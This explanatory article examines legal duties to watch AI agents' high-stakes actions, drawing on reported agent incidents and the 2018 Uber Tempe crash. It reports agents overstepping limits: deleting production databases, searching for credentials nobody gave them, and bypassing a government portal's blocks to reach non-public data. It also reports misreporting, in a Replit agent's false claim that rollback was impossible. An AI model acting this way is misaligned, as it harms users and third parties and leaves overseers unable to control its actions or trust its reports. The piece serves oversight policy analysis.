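# Duties to watch AI agents' high-stakes actions in real time

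## What a duty to watch an AI agent means

A duty to watch an AI agent is an obligation, imposed by a statute, regulator or contract, to observe the agent's consequential actions as they happen and to stop the harmful ones. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. For example, an agent can send a customer a refund, while a chatbot can only draft a letter promising one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts today's agents into nine categories, including customer service, recruitment, coding and accounting, and notes that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define "agent". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) includes "only limited human oversight" in its definition. This creates a difficulty for a duty to watch, because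 people buy agents largely so that they do not have to watch them.

### One invoice, five tool calls

An accounting agent might be asked to pay a supplier's invoice for €40,000 (the figures are invented; the steps follow the accounting category of Nannini and colleagues). It works through tool calls, which are single requests to other programs. It opens the PDF, reads the supplier, amount and bank details, and fetches the matching purchase order. It then records the invoice in the accounting system, instructs the bank to pay, and emails the supplier a confirmation. Between calls, the model reads the last result and chooses the next call.

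*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an AI agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment in which the agent runs, and a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around the model. Controls could be placed in any of these parts. For example, the harness can include a rule that a person must confirm each payment before it goes out.

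Now suppose the invoice is forged and carries a fraudster's account number. Opening the PDF and fetching the purchase order do no damage. The accounting entry is wrong, but a clerk can correct it. The payment, however, sends €40,000 to the fraudster, who can move it on within minutes, and the genuine supplier, who had no say in the use of an agent, may go unpaid. The payment is therefore a high-stakes action, meaning one whose harm would be large, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not agree to the risk. Any one of these is enough. The email cannot be unsent either, but a mistaken confirmation would require little more than an apology.

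Researchers weigh these properties differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and defend software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes by how a user could recover from them, but it does not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action that someone can later compensate for may hurt people in the meantime. For example, a supplier who gets the €40,000 a month late may have missed a payroll. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds a test of scope, based on whether the effect stays among the user's own files and accounts or reaches another party.

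High-stakes calls seem to be rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and classed about 8,000 (0.8%) as apparently irreversible. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not tell which actions were real and which were simulated. If it is anywhere near right, a person with a duty to watch every call would give nearly all of their attention to calls that someone could undo.

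### Watching, approving and reviewing

"Human oversight" covers several activities that have very different effects on the forged invoice.

Under real-time monitoring, a person watches an agent's actions as they happen and has the power to stop them. For example, the supervisor (the person assigned to watch, approve or stop the agent's actions) sees an unfamiliar account number on a payment and halts the agent before the bank releases the money. A clerk who could see the payment but not block it would not meet this definition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise defines real-time oversight by the ability to halt, modify or override a single output before harm occurs.

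Under a prior approval rule, an agent prepares an action, such as a transfer, but doesn't carry it out until its supervisor says yes. Anthropic's products let users set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. In its guidance on agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends approval checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Users can also approve a whole plan in advance, with far fewer interruptions. But a plan to "match the invoice, then pay it" looks the same whether the invoice is real or forged, because the agent has not yet opened the file.

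After-the-fact review means checking actions once they are complete. An auditor who finds a strange account in the month's payments can prevent a second transfer to it, but the first €40,000 has already gone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that reviewing a sample of decisions is practical where volumes are high, but the harm may already have happened by the time anyone sees it.

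Firms can blur these lines, sometimes without meaning to. If an agent sends money and then displays "Payment made. OK?", a person still clicks a button, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes that kind of exchange as notification, not control. The same caution applies to Anthropic's finding that 73% of tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", because that human could have been approving the calls, watching them or reading a log the next day.

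### Who owes the duty

Three parties could owe a duty to watch the invoice payment. The supervisor is the accounts clerk. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and assigns its supervisors, is the clerk's employer. The developer, the organisation that builds the model or the agent, is the software company. The EU AI Act uses "provider" to mean roughly the same thing as "developer".

The clerk, the employer and the developer have different powers. The clerk can watch the screen, but only the employer can decide how many agents the clerk watches at once (the span of supervision) and whether the clerk has other work to do meanwhile. Only the developer can build a stop control that works, or an agent that pauses before it pays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly. Developers build the oversight interfaces and the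 means for agents to pause for human input, and deployers choose the mix of oversight and match it to the risk and reversibility of each action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, in practice, the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "review" and "double-check" while giving them hardly any means of doing so. A law that placed the duty on the clerk alone would entrench this arrangement, even when the employer had given that clerk forty agents to watch.

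### When a duty is enforceable

A duty is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach, prove it and impose a sanction.

Breaches are hard to detect because most do no harm. If the clerk ignores the screen all afternoon and every invoice happens to be genuine, nobody loses money and nobody complains. The breach comes to light only if someone investigates or an insider reports it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe three ways authorities can learn of violations of the EU AI Act: reports that companies must file, alerts from outsiders such as whistleblowers, and the authorities' own investigations.

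Proof that someone watched properly depends on what the system records. A log may show that the clerk clicked "approve" two seconds after the request appeared, which is decent evidence that nobody read the invoice. There is much less evidence when a supervisor only has to watch. One who watched closely for an hour and saw nothing wrong produces the same log as one who was asleep, unless the deployer also records eye movements or tests the supervisor with planted errors.

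The sanction may be a fine, an order to withdraw the product or the loss of a licence. How well it deters depends on both its size and the odds of getting caught. If a firm that skips supervision has a 1% chance of paying a €10,000 fine, the expected cost is €100. That is probably less than a day of a supervisor's wages, so a firm that cares only about cost would skip the supervision.

A duty to watch is a duty of conduct, meaning an obligation to do something, whereas liability for a result attaches to the harm itself. If the clerk studies the forged invoice carefully, finds nothing wrong with it, and the money disappears, the clerk has kept the duty to watch, though the company may still owe the supplier €40,000. A clerk who sleeps through an afternoon of genuine invoices has breached the duty but harmed nobody. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes liability for a result.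 As Nannini and colleagues describe it, producers are strictly liable for damage that defective software causes, so a claimant need not show that anybody was careless.

An inspector can enforce a duty of conduct before anything goes wrong, but a firm can satisfy it by seating an inattentive person in front of a screen. Liability for a result gives the firm a reason to find whatever works, including methods no legislator thought of, but it applies only after the loss and requires someone to trace the harm to a cause. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this tracing to be difficult with agents, since the model, an external tool and the deployer's settings may combine to produce a bad outcome.

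### The timing condition

Whether watching can prevent anything depends on a simple inequality. Time to harm is the interval between the start of an action and the point at which its damage can no longer be prevented. Within that interval the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the stop:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

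The table applies this to two illustrative cases with invented step times. The nine-second figure comes from Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which relays a company founder's account of losing a database and its backups to a single call.

| Step | Harm complete in 9 seconds | Harm complete in 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
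| Understand | 8 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Decide | 4 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Stop | 2 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total | 17 seconds | 22 minutes |
| Outcome | 8 seconds too late | 23 minutes to spare |

Closer attention would not have prevented the loss in the nine-second case, because the other steps would still have taken 14 seconds even if the supervisor had noticed immediately. A supervisor who broke a duty to watch in that case would have done something wrong, but the breach would not have caused the loss.

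In the 45-minute case, the outcome depends on how soon the supervisor notices. The supervisor needs 17 minutes after noticing, so they must notice within 28 minutes. Someone who checks the screen every half hour could notice after 30 minutes and finish after 47, two minutes too late. A duty to check every ten minutes would leave a comfortable margin.

AI agents can work for seconds or for many minutes before stopping. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds at a time, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Each stretch can contain many actions, so the time between any one action and the harm it causes may be far shorter.

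Prior approval works for actions that can wait, because the agent does not act until a person says yes. The clerk can take an hour to review the invoice, and the only effect is a later payment. Where delay is itself harmful, as when an agent is defending a network against an attack in progress, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, requiring approval for each action is no longer an option.

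### Tired watchers, and the dispute over them

The step times above assume an alert person, but people do not stay alert. Vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events during prolonged watching. The EDPS discusses the 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, as a failure of human monitoring by the safety driver. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, as when a supervisor looks at a wrong account number and assumes the agent has checked it. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny when a person must approve many routine actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents it as a dilemma for designers, since too many prompts lead people to approve reflexively and too few let irreversible damage through.

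Supporters of a duty to watch start from actions that cannot be undone. If an agent can empty an account or wipe a database, they want a responsible person present who can prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues argue on technical grounds that somebody has to assess a flexible agent's behaviour while it runs, because no one can list in advance everything it might do and checking its output afterwards misses errors. The argument for a sanction is financial. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that oversight can add significant cost and reduce the autonomy that makes agents worth buying. A firm that pays for a supervisor is therefore at a disadvantage against firms that do not, and supporters doubt that many will pay unless the law makes skipping supervision more expensive.

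Critics reply that people cannot do the job. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic system because it outperforms the operator and then ask the operator to check it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. Mitchell and colleagues, who support oversight, add that prolonged use of AI systems erodes the skills a supervisor needs. On this view, a legal duty would mainly settle whom to blame, without making the clerk faster or more alert. The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats for failures that began with the design of the system or the organisation around it.

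## Agent incidents that people noticed too late

In spring 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database in nine seconds. That June, another agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and its developer did not find out until August. Even an alert supervisor could not have reacted before the deletion was complete. There may have been time to stop the June intrusion, but nobody was watching.

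A duty to watch could shorten or prevent harm that nobody is observing, but it does little about a command that finishes before a person has read it. Most of the incidents below involve both, so whether watching would have helped depends on which step a supervisor would have had to catch.

### Two deleted databases

The nine-second deletion happened at PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* relays founder Jer Crane's account. The agent hit a problem with a credential, searched local files for another way in and found an access token with broad permissions. It used the token to instruct Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume. Railway's system did not require confirmation. The volume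 held recent backups and the production database, the live copy that customers depend on.

Once the deletion command went out, a supervisor had too little time to step in. The better chance came earlier, when the agent searched files for a credential nobody had given it. That search was already outside its task, and someone following its log could have stopped it then. Headlines reported how long the deletion took but not how long the search took, so it is unclear how much more time the supervisor would have had.

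This sequence of events may not be fully accurate. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* points out that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation of what it did. A model generates such an explanation afterwards, when someone asks for it, and the explanation can be wrong in ways that a server log usually isn't.

PocketOS eventually got its data back. Railway also changed its system to delay deletions, which lengthens the time to harm. If a volume is kept for a day after the delete command, a person who reads the log the next morning can still save it.

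The other deletion took place in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where an agent writes software from a user's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change, but the agent deleted the production database anyway.

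In a post of 18 July, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin dated the deletion to the end of the previous day, so he found out within about a day, possibly much sooner. Deleting a database usually takes one command, so he would probably have had only seconds to react even if he had been at the screen.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent delayed the repair by wrongly telling him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible because it had destroyed every version. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* quotes a later post in which Lemkin reports that the rollback worked, and The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described the feature, including its effect on database changes. Lemkin was relying on the agent that had caused the damage to tell him how bad it was. A supervisor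 needs some other way to check, such as a list of backups that the agent cannot edit or summarise.

### The Kiro outage and the dispute over its cause

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business use to track their spending, failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the interruption at about 13 hours. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment" (quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages and, as quoted by The Decoder, that "the engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue without intervention."

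Amazon rejects this account of the cause. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon also objects to the word "outage".

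The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which concedes that they were involved. AWS said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was working in a role with broader permissions than expected. If so, a person's mistake gave the agent those permissions, but this doesn't show whether an engineer working by hand in the same role would have decided to delete the environment.

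The 13 hours include the time engineers needed to restore the service, so they don't measure inattention. Restoration probably took up most of that time, since people tend to notice quickly when a service stops working. The timing condition concerns the interval between Kiro's decision to delete the environment and the deletion. If the agent displayed its plan and waited, an engineer had as long as they liked to intervene, but if it went straight from plan to command, the engineer probably had seconds, as Lemkin did.

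### Two hours of exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, Meta confirmed an incident in which an employee followed faulty advice from an AI agent and exposed large amounts of company and user data to engineers who had no authority to see it. An engineer had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted a reply without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

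The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta rated it "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its internal scale. Knowles (2026) reports in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* that Meta said the data did not leak outside the company.

Unlike a deletion, which happens at a single moment, a data exposure grows as more people get the chance to look. Closing off the data after ten minutes would have prevented over 90% of the two-hour exposure, though it would not have undone any access colleagues had already had. Monitoring could therefore have helped Meta, provided the supervisor was watching the right thing. The agent's own log would have shown the incident as a forum reply, which hardly looks like a high-stakes action. The visible sign of trouble was a change in who could open which data, and a duty that covered only the agent's tool calls would not have required the supervisor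 to watch for that.

### The Medicare portal

The agent behind the Australian intrusion belonged to OpenAI, which had given it a question about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Services Australia portal with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks.

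The later dates come mainly from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged these messages into a timeline.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am (18 June in UTC) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
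| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

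The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agent's action still counts as high-stakes because the people running the portal had not agreed to any risk from OpenAI's test.

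A person watching this run would have had a reasonable chance to halt it between the first refusal and the first non-public file, although an agent can get from one to the other quickly. The refusals were a usable warning, and the agent had already failed at one Australian agency before it reached the portal. But nobody could have watched every run. OpenAI found the intrusion in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one second per run, a single reviewer would need almost 32 years without sleep to get through each billion. At this scale, software has to pick out the suspicious runs and either pause them or alert a person, who can start to react only after the alert.

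In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), Ax Sharma of the security firm Manifold Security argued that if one of the best-resourced AI companies "can't see its own agent" in real time, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. The August review, however, suggests that OpenAI had kept enough of a record to find the intrusion once it looked, but lacked a check on that record while the agent was running in June. The portal's operator also had a chance to notice. Albanese said that the government's investigation would ask why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

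Live monitoring would not have prevented the delay after OpenAI knew of the breach. At least 29 days passed between its internal record and its email, a gap that the company attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email then sat unread for a day and a half, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A deadline for reporting incidents would address the delay more directly than a duty to watch. In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that recommended that officials consider such deadlines, but the review created no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

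OpenAI had begun its review because of a larger incident in July 2026. Roughly 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR summarised in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main attack began on 8 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were its own.

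### What could have stopped each action

Watching is only one of several controls. The table gives a judgement on each incident, assuming the supervisor was awake and competent and the reports are broadly accurate.

| Incident | Real-time monitoring | Prior approval | Narrower permissions | Backups or delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Only during the search for a credential | Yes, if the approver knew what the volume held | Yes | A delay would have helped; the recent backups went with the volume |
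| Replit | Probably not | Yes, if software enforced it | Yes | Limited the loss |
| Kiro | Only if the plan was visible before the deletion | Probably | Yes | Could have shortened the repair |
| Meta | Could have shortened the exposure | Doubtful | Yes | No |
| Medicare | Possibly, with automated alerts | Impractical for every web request | Yes | No |

None of the deletions was urgent, so waiting for approval would have done little harm. But an approval rule has to be enforced where the agent cannot override it. Lemkin's instruction to ask permission was in effect such a rule, and it failed because it existed only in the conversation. A rule in the harness would have blocked the command until he approved it. Railway could have enforced a similar rule by requiring confirmation of any deletion.

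Even an enforced rule depends on what the approver knows. According to The Verge, PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed this kind of access. Someone there who saw a request to delete a volume might have assumed the volume was a harmless test copy and approved the request. The problem is worse in the Meta case, where the exposure happened after a person carried out the agent's advice. Another approver would have helped only if they understood the system better than that person did.

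Narrower permissions would have worked in all five incidents, and they don't depend on anyone watching at the critical moment. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot delete it. Replit took this approach afterwards, when its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between the development database, where the agent works, and the production one. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also introduced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without putting live code at risk. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have confined its test to saved copies of public pages, though it would then have learned less about how the agent behaves on the open internet. Services Australia could also have acted. The portal was an old system, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected platform.

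People lose track of permissions, which weakens them as a safeguard. The PocketOS token and the AWS role both allowed more than the people using them believed. The deployer has to check what each credential can do before the agent starts, which is closer to an inspection than to real-time monitoring.

The incidents also differ in who suffered. Lemkin was both the supervisor and the main victim. PocketOS lost its own data, although its car rental customers depended on that data too. Supervisors who suffer the loss themselves already have a strong reason to be careful, and a fine would probably add little. But the people running the Medicare portal had no part in OpenAI's test and no way to supervise it, and the users whose data became visible inside Meta had no say in how its engineers used an agent. The case for an enforceable duty is stronger in those two cases, because the firm controlling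 the agent does not bear all the harm from the agent's mistakes.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Nobody can use a handful of publicised cases to estimate how often agents fail. That would require knowing, for example, how many times agents had the power to delete a database, and no public count of that exists. The count of failures is also unreliable, because a company that quietly restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The PocketOS and Replit cases became known because angry founders posted about them, and the Kiro case because employees talked to a newspaper. The Medicare intrusion came to light only because OpenAI went back through old runs, and developers that have not done so may have similar incidents on record without knowing it.

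Collections of news reports also contain many failures of supervision but almost none of its successes, because there is usually no story to report when a supervisor stops an agent from deleting the wrong database. We can learn from them how supervision fails, but not how often it works.

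## The safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash

Somebody was supposed to be watching the car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, but in most of the agent incidents it is unclear whether anybody had that job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat. Her main job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, but she was looking down towards her phone.

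Vasquez watched a machine act and could stop it, as could a person supervising an AI agent that pays invoices. The crash left unusually good evidence. The car recorded what its sensors detected, a camera inside it recorded Vasquez's face, and a streaming company had records of her viewing. The fullest account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board (NTSB) is the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and does not assign legal blame.

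### The last six seconds

Uber's driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object, for example as a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted the object's path from its class and past movement.

The system had trouble predicting Herzberg's path for two reasons. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of an object's movement whenever it changed the object's class, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg.

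| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classes her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a stationary bicycle, then as one travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
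| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez's steering switches the system off | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

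The system suppressed braking because Uber worried about false alarms. Braking violently for a hazard that isn't there is also dangerous, so Uber had built in a one-second pause during which the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The system did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within Uber's limit on braking force. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

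That limit was 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, but police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 74 feet from Herzberg when the system recognised the emergency. If the brakes had acted instantly, the car would have stopped in about 68 feet at 0.92 g and about 88 feet at Uber's limit. Brakes take a moment to act, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

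The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo had concluded that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

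### Whether watching would have helped

An attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash or reduced its force. The car was coming out of a curve when its radar first detected Herzberg, and drivers in a curve do not usually look beyond their own lane. But by 3.9 seconds before impact the road ahead was straight, nothing blocked the view, and the streetlights lit her path. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

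This is less than the nine seconds it took to delete the PocketOS database, but it would likely have been enough here. A driver who sees a person in the road needs only a moment to understand the danger, and Uber told its operators to keep a foot hovering over the brake. By contrast, someone supervising a coding agent has to read a command, work out what it will delete and find the stop button.

### How Uber supervised its supervisors

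When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. That autumn, Uber gave both tasks to a single operator. The company said a new tablet had made recording simpler and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators.

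The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator eliminated a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do. That operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person could also have spotted a hazard or told the driver to put the phone away. Still, an operator in one car has much less to supervise than remote staff who look after several driverless cars at once.

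Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at every operator, but its managers told the NTSB that they usually checked the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using their phones while supervising cars. They retrained nine and dismissed nine.

Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. While the car was moving on public roads on the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

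Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity. Records from her streaming account showed a television show playing from 9.16pm until 9.59pm, a minute after the crash. Inattention is usually hard to prove, but Uber's camera had recorded evidence of it. The company made little use of that evidence before the fatal crash.

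The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to address their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB welcomed both changes but said they only began to address the problem.

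### What long watching does to attention

Even people who try hard to pay attention get worse at it over time. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour of a two-hour session and about 26% in the second, and the rate rose only slightly after that.

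Emily Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found a similar pattern in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). In their simulator, people monitoring a self-driving car detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

Better automation can make the problem worse. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, because experience gives them no reason to expect one. Vasquez had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the car driving itself. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, pointed to those uneventful trips when he asked why anyone would watch a show in the driver's seat.

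Vigilance decrement probably does not explain the crash, though. Mackworth's subjects were trying to watch and gradually failed. Vasquez's show was playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so watching the road that evening had not worn out her attention. The NTSB calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is a better explanation if complacency is understood as a habit formed over months.

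The two problems need different remedies. Breaks and short shifts help a person who is trying to watch, but not one who has decided not to. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The performance of Mackworth's subjects had declined well before two hours, so that was probably still too long to go without a break. The chime deals with deliberate distraction more directly, but it only detects where a person's eyes are pointing, so it misses someone who faces the road while thinking about something else.

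### The prosecution

Vasquez had legal duties. Arizona law required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and banned them from watching television while driving. Uber had far fewer duties. The governor's order in force when Uber began testing required only that someone, inside or outside the car, direct its movement if necessary. A later order, issued 17 days before the crash, told companies testing with a person in the car to follow existing law. It did not require them to apply for permission or to explain how they would keep their operators attentive.

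Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so Sheila Polk, the county attorney of Yavapai County, decided whether to charge the company. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. She returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges. She also recommended an expert analysis of the collision video, which she thought probably misrepresented what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

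Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to CarAdvice's *Uber autonomous car ‘driver’ pleads guilty to fatal crash in the US*. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also required her to repay the victims' economic losses. It left the offence "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour.

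Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023) reports that Maricopa County's prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, argued when announcing the plea that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology is in the car. This is a reasonable rule for drivers, but it doesn't cover the employer who decides how many people sit in the car and whether anyone checks on them.

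Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test there. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, Fortune reported. The only criminal conviction was Vasquez's, and because of the settlement, no civil jury weighed Uber's share of the fault against hers.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) names this kind of outcome after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, people wrongly assign responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a person who had limited control over it. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea as protecting the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

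Parts of the Tempe case fit this description closely. Vasquez did not choose to suppress braking, disable Volvo's safety system or remove the second operator. The car gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any human to respond. Her employer designed a test that relied on one person's attention as the last defence against errors it knew would happen, but rarely checked whether that person was paying attention.

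But Vasquez could have chosen not to watch a television show on her phone. Uber had trained her for three weeks and told her not to use a phone. Although she could not have stayed perfectly vigilant for an entire shift, she could have done her task at that moment. The finding that she breached her duty was therefore fair. The term "moral crumple zone" fits only what happened afterwards, when prosecutors charged her for her breach but did not charge Uber for its own.

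Vasquez's own account suggests a harder case. Suppose she really had been entering a note on the tablet, as Uber required, when Herzberg stepped into the lane. The crash could have happened in the same way, but the distraction would have been part of her job. Blaming her then would have been a clear example of what Elish describes. A law that punishes supervisors for looking away needs to account for what else their employer had told them to do.

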